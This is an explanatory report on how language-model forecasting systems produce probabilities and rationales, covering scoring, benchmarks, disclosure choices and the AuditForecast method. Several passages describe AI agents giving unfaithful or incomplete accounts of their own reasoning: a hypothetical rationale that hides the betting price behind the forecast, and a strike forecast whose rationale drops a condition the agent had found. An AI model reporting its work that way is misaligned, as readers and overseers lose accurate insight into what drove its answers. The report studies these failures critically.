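# Publishing a forecasting model's reasoning and sources: what it shows and what it cannot

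## How language models make forecasts and write reasons for them

An AI forecasting system takes a question about a future event, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by a certain date, and returns a probability. The systems in this report use large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. They weigh news, precedent and argument, as human analysts do when there is no long data series. People who forecast on public platforms usually give only a number, but a language model can easily supply an explanation with each one, and many operators publish it.

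Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and answered 7% after five. It gave four reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project aiming to end them has a tight timetable, few people would keep up a nasal spray for a mild illness, and the United States does not routinely count colds. The explanation is sensible and easy to follow, but that does not show that these reasons produced the 7%.

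### From question to probability

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline whose stages are still recognisable in later systems. A model first wrote search queries for the question. It also broke the question into sub-questions and wrote a query for each, so a question about an election led to searches on campaign finance and the economy as well as on polls. The pipeline sent these queries to news services. GPT-3.5, which was cheaper than the forecasting model, GPT-4, rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarised the articles that passed. GPT-4 received the fifteen most relevant summaries, but not the articles themselves, and made the forecast.

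The instructions told GPT-4 to restate the question, argue for and against the event, weigh the arguments and give a first probability, in that order. It then had to check whether that probability was overconfident and compare it with how often similar events had happened before. The order matters because a language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Reasons written before the probability can therefore influence it, but may not.

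GPT-4 answered each question under three different sets of instructions, and a second version of GPT-4, further trained on forecasting examples, answered three more times. A trimmed mean, an average that reduces the influence of outlying values, combined the six probabilities into one. To make the training examples, Halawi and colleagues generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning and kept 13,253, mostly those whose final probability was more accurate than the human crowd's but still close to it. This filter checked only the probability, so a bad argument that happened to end in a good probability could pass.

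Many systems finish by adjusting the probability based on their past accuracy. If events that a system put at 90% happened only 80% of the time, its operator can publish 80% whenever the system produces 90%. Halawi and colleagues tried standard corrections of this kind and found no improvement, because their averaged forecasts already matched the observed frequencies fairly well.

Newer systems let the model choose more of the steps. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. It searches or opens a page, receives the result, and uses it to choose its next step. The FutureSearch paper *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on four commercial models. The agents had short instructions to research the question, write a brief rationale, and then give a probability. Each had ten rounds to search and read. In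 a typical run, an agent took five or six minutes and read 5 to 20 pages in full. The most accurate agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cost about 55 cents a question.

One of its questions asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days, beginning between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had already begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October, two days too early to count. The agent restated the rules, ran five searches and opened several Nigerian news reports. It then wrote that the condition for "yes" had already been met, because the current strike had lasted seven days. Two turns later it wrote that the start date ruled this strike out, and began searching for signs of another. It found a statement by the union's president that members would meet again after the two weeks, and that any next phase "will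 be total and there will be no going back". It also found reports of progress in the talks and of branches voting to carry on, and settled on a forecast of 72%.

A second run of the same agent put the probability of a strike at 75%. The union suspended its warning strike on 22 October, signed an agreement with the government in December, and called no qualifying strike. Averaging helps when separate runs make different mistakes, and over the whole set of questions the mean of four agents' forecasts beat each agent's own, but here both runs made much the same mistake. FutureSearch's own stronger system, which draws on repeated runs, related forecasts and corrections based on past performance, had given the strike a 30% chance.

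Averaging and correction can produce a forecast that none of the model's written reasoning supports. Suppose an operator had averaged the 72% and the 75%, then lowered the result to 68% because past forecasts in that range had been too high. Neither run would contain an argument for 68%. To publish reasons, the operator would have to either use an explanation written for a different number or have a model write a new one after settling on 68%.

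### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. The forecast *f* is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is (*f* − *o*)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5, which someone who knows nothing about the question might give, scores 0.25 either way. On the Nigerian strike, 72% scored about 0.52 and 30% scored 0.09. A single question is weak evidence of accuracy, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Comparisons therefore use average scores over hundreds of questions.

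Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance and states 0.8 can expect a score of 0.16. Stating 0.95 to look decisive worsens the expected score to about 0.18.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Calibration is easy to achieve and worth little by itself. Suppose it rains in London on 40% of days. A forecaster who announces 40% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster, using radar, announces 70% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 70% and 10% of those days respectively. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.15.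 Liptay and colleagues call the difference of 0.09 refinement, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

One of their four agents, built on xAI's Grok 4.20, was close to the first forecaster. It had the smallest calibration error, 0.003, but the worst Brier score, 0.165. The Claude agent had a slightly larger calibration error, 0.005, but nearly twice the refinement, and its Brier score was 0.131. These figures imply that a forecaster who gave every question the same overall frequency would have scored about 0.20, so even the Grok agent's forecasts had some ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

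Brier scores also give a first hint of how much written reasoning contributes to accuracy. When Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-4 no news, it scored 0.208 answering directly and 0.209 reasoning first. In a separate comparison, adding news articles improved their pipeline's score with ordinary GPT-4 from 0.206 to 0.186. The full system scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. These results suggest that news articles improved accuracy more than written reasoning did, at least for a model of that generation.

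### How good the forecasts are now

Both of these studies used pastcasting, in which the system forecasts questions that have already resolved, using only material from before the outcome. Researchers can score the forecasts immediately, and anyone with the archive can repeat the test. The risk is leakage, because the answer may have been in the model's training data or in a later article included in the archive by mistake. Liptay and colleagues noticed that forecasts by Claude Opus 4.7, a model with more recent training data, appeared to draw on knowledge from after the questions' date. Live questions, which are still open when the system answers, avoid this risk, but researchers have to wait for the outcome before they can score the forecasts.

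The best AI forecasters now perform at about the level of professional human forecasters. The newest live comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where professionals and bots answer the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. FutureSearch (2026) publishes the newest pastcasting leaderboard, which covers evaluations from June to August 2026. On its 2,015 yes-or-no questions, FutureSearch's own system scored 0.112 (lower is better), Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116, and GPT-6 Astra, at a low effort setting, scored 0.137. FutureSearch runs the benchmark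 itself, and the leaderboard includes no human forecasters. Its checks found no sign that Claude Opus 5 knew the outcomes, though the company says that fresher background knowledge may have helped the model.

Claims stronger than rough parity remain in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The systems answered live questions, but the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this reliance on old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.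 Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, adds that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten the market price on the benchmark's market questions, where entrants are given the current price.

A good average can also hide poor individual forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) used pastcasting to test agents built on eight frontier models. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. A reader cannot tell from the average whether a particular forecast is one of the poor ones, and will naturally turn to the reasons given for it.

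### What the written reasons are

The text published with a forecast may be a rationale, a reasoning trace or a trace summary. A rationale is a short explanation written for readers. A reasoning trace is the full text the model generated before its answer, including its searches and the pages it read. A trace summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace, shown in its place. Readers can easily mistake a summary for the trace itself, even though a person or model has chosen what to leave out.

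The Nigerian forecast shows how far a rationale and a trace can differ. The rationale is a few orderly paragraphs covering why the current strike does not count, the evidence for and against a new one, and the final forecast of 72%. The trace runs to thirteen turns and includes a false start, in which the agent took the question as already settled. It also includes the union president's remark that members would meet again before deciding anything. Liptay and colleagues confirmed that the agent had paraphrased this condition during its research but left it out of the final analysis, which kept the line about no going back. Someone who read only the rationale would have thought the union more committed than it appeared from the agent's notes.

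The prompt also shapes the rationale. In the prompt it published for its in-house bots, Metaculus requires the model to describe one scenario leading to "no" and another leading to "yes", and tells it that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. A rationale from one of these bots will therefore contain both scenarios even if neither affected the probability.

Reasoning is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. It can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a system is asked whether a city's mayor will resign before July, and one of the pages it retrieves is a betting site with the price at 12%. The system publishes a forecast of 12% with this rationale: mayors under investigation seldom resign within six months, the council majority still supports this one, and no charges are expected before autumn. Every statement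 is true and the argument is good. But if someone changes the betting price to 35% and runs the system again, it forecasts 35% and gives reasons for that number. If someone instead leaves the price alone and deletes the article about the council, the forecast stays at 12%. The price determined the forecast but does not appear in the rationale. A faithful, though unimpressive, rationale would have been "the market stands at 12% and I found no reason to depart from it".

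Even the whole trace may not show how a model reached its forecast. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) caution in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a coherent trace may not be faithful, since agents can reach conclusions that their preceding steps do not support. They add that this is especially hard to detect in forecasting because the outcome is unknown when the forecast appears. Knowing the outcome later doesn't show whether the trace was faithful either. If the mayor stays in office, the 12% forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.014 and the rationale looks right, even though the number came from the betting page.

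## Deciding what to publish with a forecast

The mayor forecast depended on a betting price, but nobody could have discovered this from its rationale. Someone with a list of the pages the system had opened might have suspected it, and someone able to rerun the system without the betting page could have tested the suspicion. The mistakes outsiders can find therefore depend on what the publisher releases. Releasing more costs more money, takes more of readers' time and gives up more of the publisher's advantage over competitors.

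### From the number to the runs behind it

The least a publisher can release is a dated probability for a precisely worded question. Readers can score it once the outcome is known, but can do little else with it. The date matters because a 72% chance that a strike will begin by 31 December means something different in October, with months left, than at Christmas, with only days left. Publishing only this takes almost no effort, though rivals can copy the number.

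A rationale lets readers judge the argument and see how the forecaster understood the question. Readers of the Nigerian rationale could confirm that the agent had excluded the warning strike, but they could not confirm that the stated reasons produced the 72% forecast. A language model can write a rationale for very little money, but reading it takes time, and a fluent one may lead readers to trust the forecast more than they should.

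With a dated list of sources, readers can compare each page with the claim it is cited for and check whether anything has happened since. In the Nigerian case, they could have found the union president's full statement, including the condition missing from the rationale. Web pages change and disappear, so a lasting list needs archived copies, which can raise copyright problems.

A search log shows more because it records every query and every page opened, including pages the rationale doesn't cite. The betting page would appear in the log even if the source list omitted it. Readers can also see what the system never searched for. But publishing the log means giving up some secrecy, since rivals can copy a good search strategy and the queries may reveal what a client is worried about.

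The full trace shows false starts, the point at which a probability first appears, and any evidence the model dropped before writing the rationale. But it is long, it may reproduce other people's articles in full, and competitors can use it to train their own models. It also may not reflect how the model actually reached its forecast.

Releasing the inputs and code means releasing the saved pages, the prompts, the model's version and settings, and the program that turns the model's answers into the published number. Outsiders can then delete a source, run the system again and see whether the forecast changes, which none of the earlier levels allows. However, the publisher gives away most of its product, and outsiders must pay for each run. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts the cost of a full run at about $1 a question with a frontier model,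 and above $3 with the newest models at maximum effort. Forecasts also vary between identical runs, so a single changed forecast is weak evidence that the deleted source mattered.

If the published forecast is an average of several runs, the publisher can also release the individual runs. Two runs at 50% have the same average as one at 20% and one at 80%, but the 20% and 80% may come from different interpretations of the question. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, as the two Nigerian runs showed. Each run's probability fits on one line with the others and reveals little about the method, so a publisher can add these figures at any level. Publishing each run's reasoning as well gives readers much more to read and lets them pick the version they already agreed with.

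### Reasons or a track record

One reason to publish the reasoning behind a forecast is that people often need it to make decisions. A 55% chance of victory does little to help a campaign manager decide where to advertise. The manager needs to know which voters might change their minds. One forecaster says that senior people often glance at the calibration chart, nod, and ask how they are supposed to use the number.

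On this view, a forecast is valuable for its facts, its arguments and above all its model, an explicit calculation whose inputs a reader can change. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill an 80% chance of leaving committee, then a 70% chance of passing the first chamber and a 50% chance of passing the second, for an overall forecast of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. When the committee approves the bill, a reader can replace 0.8 with 1 and get 35%. A reader who had only the 28% would have to wait for a new forecast. Because tournaments reward accuracy across dozens of questions and leave little time for each, forecasters in them have little reason to build such models.

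Sceptics reply that reasons are expensive to produce and that people often do well without them. Few people who check the weather forecast want to see the meteorology, because the forecasts have a long record. People can also see from the numbers alone that opinion has shifted or that two forecasters disagree, which helps them decide where to ask for reasons. The sceptics add that some people ask for reasons because they distrust the numbers. Reasons written by a language model may not reassure them, because someone who suspects that the forecasters made up the number can suspect that the model made up the reasons too.

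A track record addresses that distrust more directly, and FutureSearch treats outside tournaments as its authoritative test because a company cannot grade its own work there. But building a track record takes many questions. On 1,810 questions, FutureSearch's system beat the best single-model agent in its comparison by 0.010 in average score, with a margin of error of about 0.003. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. If scores on other questions vary as much, it would be about 0.007 on 300 questions and 0.018 on 50, and the latter is larger than the difference between the two systems.

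Even a long record is a weak test of a forecaster's probabilities for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 3% to events whose true chance is 0.3%. The forecast is ten times the true chance, yet the error worsens the expected Brier score by only (0.03 − 0.003)², or about 0.0007. That error would matter a great deal to someone buying insurance against such an event, who would have to look for it in the forecaster's reasoning.

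Publishing reasons and sources also helps anyone who combines forecasts, because the probabilities alone don't show whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start at even odds and move to 70%. If they relied on the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. If each had independent evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, which is about 84%.

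A track record is a better basis for trust than published reasoning when there are many similar questions that resolve quickly, and when the user acts on the number automatically. The reasoning matters more for a single large decision, a distant or rare event, or a user who has their own information to add. It also matters when the wording of the question is in doubt.

### What publishers release

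Wording caused much of the disagreement in a recent forecasting exercise on American politics. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) as a searchable page. It shows rationales from three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, beside the systems' probabilities and those of Metaculus forecasters. The rationales are unedited except for formatting, and resolved and annulled questions stay on the page. The page also gives the dates of the forecasts. Mantic's are from 16 June and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, so a gap between the two may reflect eight weeks of news.

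One question asked whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 7%, Mantic at 24%, FutureSearch at 99% and Preseen at 100%. The last two would have looked overconfident from the numbers alone, but both explained in their rationales that the event had already happened. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) recounts that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress in January, less than six months after leaving active duty. This met the question's criteria, and Metaculus resolved it as "yes". Mantic's rationale did not discuss her.

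Evidence that FutureSearch cited also led Metaculus to resolve a second question, about a government contract for a political donor. Metaculus annulled a third, about mergers, because its criteria were faulty. But on four more questions, one or both of these systems gave a high probability based on a reading of past events that Bright Line Watch did not find sufficient. Preseen gave a 98% probability that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus forecasters gave 3%. The rationales showed where the disagreement lay in all seven cases, but somebody still had to compare the evidence with the criteria to find out who was right.

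The overall figures fit this explanation. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was 0.30 for 2025–2026 and 0.88 for 2027–2028, when none of the events could yet have happened.

FutureSearch publishes its past forecasts but not its method. It has released 1,417 resolved questions, nearly all with a research summary averaging about 12,000 characters. Each question comes with the dates between which the agent could search, the agent's probability and rationale, and the outcome. A single score combines skill at research with skill at forecasting from given evidence, and the research summaries let outsiders separate the two. When agents did their own research, those running on Claude Opus 4.6 forecast best, but when every model received the same evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast best.

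The system averages repeated runs, but the dataset has only one probability and one rationale per question, so readers cannot see how much the runs differed. FutureSearch says it keeps the production system's internals private, so readers cannot rebuild the live product either. Publishing the forecasts but not the internals makes commercial sense, because old forecasts with known outcomes have little resale value and let customers inspect the quality of the work.

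WorldMonitor, a website that tracks conflicts, markets and supply chains, discloses far more about how it reaches a number. Fixed rules set the probability, which is sometimes blended with a prediction-market price. A language model then writes the scenario text with the probability already in its prompt. For a conflict zone, the starting probability is 35% when the Uppsala Conflict Data Program has counted ten violent events, and it rises to 85% at a hundred. The forecast comes from that count, even if the scenario discusses troop movements and failed talks in a way that may be sensible. WorldMonitor also discloses that a language model does influence the probability in some market and supply-chain forecasts, by extracting signals from the news that feed into the rules.

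So WorldMonitor's readers can inspect the method but have no evidence yet that it works. On 7 October 2026, the site put its accuracy record under audit and withdrew the scores. It will restore them when the record covers at least 30 separate forecasts, including at least five that came true and at least five that did not. Until then, WorldMonitor tells readers to treat a percentage as an estimate produced by its rules, not as proven odds.

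*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier public system, FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on GPT-4o that answered any question a visitor typed. It listed key facts from its sources, gave reasons for and against, and moved from a tentative probability to a final one. Visitors could open the prompt and read the instructions for these steps, including one to adjust for negative and sensational news coverage. The bot's claimed accuracy on 177 past events was 87.7%, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, a difference within the 1.4-point margin of error.

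Tournament organisers can ask for more than the public sees. The rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) require every bot to post a public comment explaining its reasoning for each forecast. Bot makers must also be willing to share their code or describe how the bot works, and to let Metaculus staff inspect the code. For the summer tournament, Metaculus (2026) made prizes conditional on a survey about the bot.

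This division goes back to the first tournament in 2024, when Metaculus said it did not want to force entrants to disclose prompts and architecture because that would discourage companies with private technology. Its rules at the time disqualified any forecast without a rationale but did not score the rationale's quality, so a bot maker had little to gain from a careful one. Metaculus publishes the code and prompts of its own bots, which cannot win prizes.

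### What the laboratories show of a trace

An operator that wants to publish the full trace may not have it, because most forecasting systems run on commercial models, and the lab that owns the model decides how much of its reasoning to return.

OpenAI set the pattern in September 2024 with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the raw text, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It argued that monitoring would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and that it therefore should not show users the raw text.

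Anthropic did the opposite in February 2025, when it made the raw trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible. Three months later, with Claude 4, it began using a smaller model to summarise long traces and offered some customers the full text on request. Anthropic says in its documentation that summaries prevent misuse. Google also introduced summaries for developers in May 2025, saying that a more structured format would make the model's thinking easier to understand and debug. These policies can change from one model to the next, as Anthropic's did, so an operator has to check the terms for the exact model it uses.

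Even under these restrictions, the operator has its prompts and every answer the model returned. An agent's searches also usually pass through the operator's own software, which can save each query, each page and the time of each request. The operator can therefore publish a complete search log, and often the inputs too, even when it has only a summary of the model's reasoning. It should label that text as a summary and name the model that wrote it.

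### Copying, independence and confidential sources

Competitors can copy a forecast at any level of disclosure. The 2024 Metaculus rules allowed bots to use any publicly available forecast, including those on Metaculus. A published rationale helps a rival more than the forecast alone, since it may contain a fact that everyone else has missed. Somebody who reads about Lacore's candidacy can move their forecast from 7% to 99% without doing any research. This is good for the public but discouraging for a company that paid for the search.

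Copying also makes averages less accurate, because errors that forecasters copy from each other do not cancel out. Suppose each of *n* forecasters has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average's error is then σ² × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]. With ten independent forecasters, this is a tenth of σ². If reading each other's reasons raises the correlation to 0.5, it is 55% of σ², and adding more forecasters cannot bring it below half.

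Reading other people's reasons can also make each forecaster better, which lowers σ², because it supplies facts they missed. But a persuasive, mistaken argument moves everyone's forecasts in the same direction. Publishers can get most of the benefit by choosing when to release the reasons. Under its 2024 rules, Metaculus hid bots' comments from rivals until a question closed, then made them public. In a later tournament, the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots but let the professionals see each other's. Where a question stays open for months, a publisher can collect a sealed, independent forecast from everyone, share the reasons, and then collect a second, better-informed forecast.

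Confidential sources are harder to handle, because delay may not make them safe to reveal. A bot maker should not put them in a tournament comment, since Metaculus (2025) accepts no obligation to keep entries confidential. If an informant's tip moved a forecast from 35% to 55% and the publisher simply omits the tip, the rationale will support 35% rather than the published 55%. The publisher can instead say that it has withheld a source that raised the forecast, or publish a separate forecast made without that source. Even the size of the gap between the two forecasts may tell an insider what the informant said, in which case the publisher may have to release only the forecast based on public sources.

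## Writing reasons that lead to the number

A published rationale needs to support the number published with it. Many rationales list arguments for and against an event and then state a probability. A reader can accept every argument and still not know whether they add up to 25% or 45%. Some newer systems also make the model show a calculation, which makes the rationale easier to check. Showing the calculation may also make the forecast more accurate, though the evidence for that is weaker.

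### Whether writing reasons helps the forecaster

People judge their chances of being right more accurately after writing down why they might be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely their choice was to be correct. People were better calibrated when they listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing. In a second experiment, people chose first and gave reasons afterwards. Writing a reason against the chosen answer reduced overconfidence, but writing a reason for it did not. A rationale that only defends the published forecast may therefore do little to reduce its writer's overconfidence.

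People reason differently depending on when they learn that they will have to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that people think more self-critically if they know, before forming an opinion, that they must explain their reasoning process to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this after committing to an opinion tend to look for ways to defend it.

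Written reasons may help a forecast's readers more than they help the forecaster. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for reasoning in a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters. Those who answered for their accuracy made more accurate forecasts. But those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more usefully, which improved the accuracy of people who read their explanations.

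The evidence on language models is mixed. Liptay and colleagues gave their Claude Opus 4.6 agent either a short prompt or an elaborate one with advice on good forecasting, and it scored 0.131 with both. The short prompt already asked for a rationale, so this did not compare reasoning with no reasoning. The elaborate prompt did improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, from 0.141 to 0.129, when the researchers supplied the evidence and the model could not search. In an older comparison by Halawi and colleagues, GPT-4 without news did no better when it reasoned first than when it gave no reasoning.

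Keeping a running summary of the evidence has helped some models forecast. In Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster agent rewrites a short record at every step of its research. The record holds a current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. Murphy compared this agent with a version that searched in the same way but kept no record. On 200 prediction-market questions, the record improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025, converted from the rescaled score he reports. Gemini 3 Flash gained nearly as much, but GPT-5.4 did not gain at all. Murphy does not know why the models differ. The record may have steadied the Gemini models' judgement or led them to better searches.

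Operators can also change how much a model reasons by adjusting its effort setting, which controls how much text it generates before answering. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. An ordinary search agent was markedly less accurate at low effort, while the accuracy of their own system, AuditForecast, changed little. A higher setting may also lead an agent to search more, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. FutureSearch's newest forecasting leaderboard lists no model at two effort levels, so it can't be used to measure that effect either.

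There is more evidence on web research, which is only part of forecasting. In February, Mühlbacher (2026) reported in *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* that high effort raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 55.0% on research tasks but lowered GPT-5 from 49.6% to 48.1%. Higher effort has since helped newer GPT and Gemini models too. By June, FutureSearch's results on the same benchmark showed GPT-5.5 rising from 48.7% at low effort to 54.0% at high, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 44.5% to 47.8%.

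None of these experiments compares a current model's forecasts with and without written reasons on the same evidence, so an operator should not assume that asking for a rationale makes the forecast more accurate. The stronger argument for a rationale is that somebody can check it, and that argument holds only if the number follows from the reasons.

### Numbers that depart from their reasons

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a forecast that contradicted the agent's own arithmetic. The question, set in October 2025, was whether New York City's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million, and that general elections had typically drawn 1.22 times as many ballots as primaries. It multiplied the two and got 1.34 million, above the threshold. It then called the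 ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast a 25% chance, but more than 2.0 million people voted.

The agent was right that the ratio was unstable, but that does not justify a forecast of 25%. If the true ratio was as likely to be above 1.22 as below it, the chance of passing 1.3 million was a little over half. An unstable ratio is a reason to move towards 50%, because turnout could miss the estimate in either direction. To go as low as 25%, the agent needed a reason to expect an unusually low ratio.

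The actual ratio was above 1.8 and the agent's estimate was a third too low, so Schwarz gives the calculation too much credit in saying that the agent backed away from a conclusion it had worked out correctly. The agent was right to distrust the ratio, but it should not have treated that doubt as evidence for "no".

His other examples are less clear. The same agent gave an 8% chance that the United Nations Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year. It had described how this later happened, with the United States sponsoring a resolution that endorsed its own peace plan. But a forecaster can, without contradiction, describe how something might happen and think it unlikely. In another case, the agent put the chance of a large fall in the Argentine peso at 85%. That number matched its reasoning, but the reasoning was lopsided, with seven paragraphs on why the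 peso would fall and one bullet point on the election result that prevented it.

These cases all come from a review of the agent's worst forecasts, so they don't show how often the number fails to match the reasons. Liptay and colleagues had human experts examine 130 poor forecasts, and the experts found serious reasoning errors in 24. In one recurring type of error, the agent analyzed the question well but then moved to a more cautious number.

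Cao and colleagues give a vaguer example of the problem. On the morning of 19 May 2026, they asked several agents whether Apple's shares would close above $300 that day, which required a 0.7% rise from the previous close of $297.84. An agent built on OpenAI's o3-deep-research assumed that daily moves were symmetric with a standard deviation of about 1%, and wrote that this made the chance "on the order of 30–40%". With a normal distribution, those assumptions give 23%. The agent then listed the stock's momentum and the market's weakness, called the question a coin toss, and settled on 45%. Each sentence sounds reasonable, but the final number is almost twice what the agent's own assumptions imply.

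Operators can look for such gaps before publishing. They can delete the probability from a rationale, ask a person or another model what forecast the reasons support, and review the cases where that forecast is far from the deleted one. This checks only whether the reasons fit the number, not whether they produced it.

### How AuditForecast builds a probability

AuditForecast tries to prevent the gap by making the agent calculate the forecast from parts it must write down. The system consists of instructions and a required output format for a single agent, which can search the web and run code.

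The agent starts with a quick search on the current situation. It then chooses a statistical model that suits the question, records the assumptions, and searches for the figures the model needs. Code calculates a base probability from these, the chance of the event if things continue as expected. If no model fits, the agent estimates the base probability from a general assessment.

Next, the agent looks for recent or unusual developments that could change the outcome. It must exclude anything the base probability already reflects (the scope check). If the base comes from opinion polls, for example, the agent cannot count a candidate's lead in those polls again. It must also treat developments with the same underlying cause as one factor (the independence check). For example, a minister's resignation might cause both a fall in the government's poll ratings and a rebellion in parliament.

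The agent gives each remaining factor an odds multiplier. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The multiplier estimates how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not:

multiplier = P(evidence | yes) / P(evidence | no)

A multiplier above 1 favours "yes", and one below 1 favours "no". By Bayes' rule, the final odds are the base odds multiplied by all the multipliers, if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Final odds of *o* convert to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

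Suppose that 30% of comparable bills become law. The base odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. The agent finds that the party leader has endorsed this bill and gives that a multiplier of 1.5. It also finds that the parliamentary calendar is crowded and gives that a multiplier of 0.8. The final odds are 0.429 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.514, and the forecast is 0.514/1.514, or 34%.

Now suppose the agent also finds an article about the bill's growing momentum, gives it another factor of 1.5, and fails to notice that the article is about the same endorsement. The odds rise to 0.771 and the forecast goes up ten points to 44%, even though the agent has learned nothing new.

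Multiplying odds also keeps the probability between 0% and 100%. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but raises 98% only to 99%. Adding the same 17 points to 98% would give 115%.

On the Apple question, AuditForecast used a standard model in which the share price drifts neither up nor down. The latest overnight price was $296.71, and the agent estimated a daily volatility of 1.53% from past price movements and option prices. This put the threshold 0.721 standard deviations away, which gives a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308.

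It found three factors. It used a multiplier of 0.85 because stock-index futures had fallen overnight, 0.78 because Apple had traded above $300 on four recent days but closed above it on only one, and 1.12 because of strong earnings and a share buyback. The final odds were 0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 = 0.229, or a forecast of 19%. The shares did not close above $300. One outcome doesn't show that 19% was better than 45%, but a reader can find the step they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks the recent failures to stay above $300 don't matter can replace 0.78 with 1 and get 23%.

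### How much accuracy the calculation adds

Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026. They compared it with an ordinary search agent running on the same model and with the market price at the time of the forecast. These are the Brier scores on two prediction markets:

| Model | Market | Ordinary search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
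| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

AuditForecast beat the ordinary agent in every row, and again on a third set of questions from the FutureX benchmark. It beat the market price in four of six rows. With GPT-5.4, the comparison covers 562 Polymarket questions and 220 Kalshi questions.

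The question set suited the method because every question resolved within a week of the forecast, and 369 of the 562 Polymarket questions asked whether a value would cross a threshold, for which standard formulas exist. Many of those questions also share an outcome in effect, since one strong day on the stock market settles dozens of them together. The set therefore provides less evidence than 562 independent questions would, and the published scores have no margins of error. The results are little evidence of whether the method would help forecast a strike in Nigeria or a coup.

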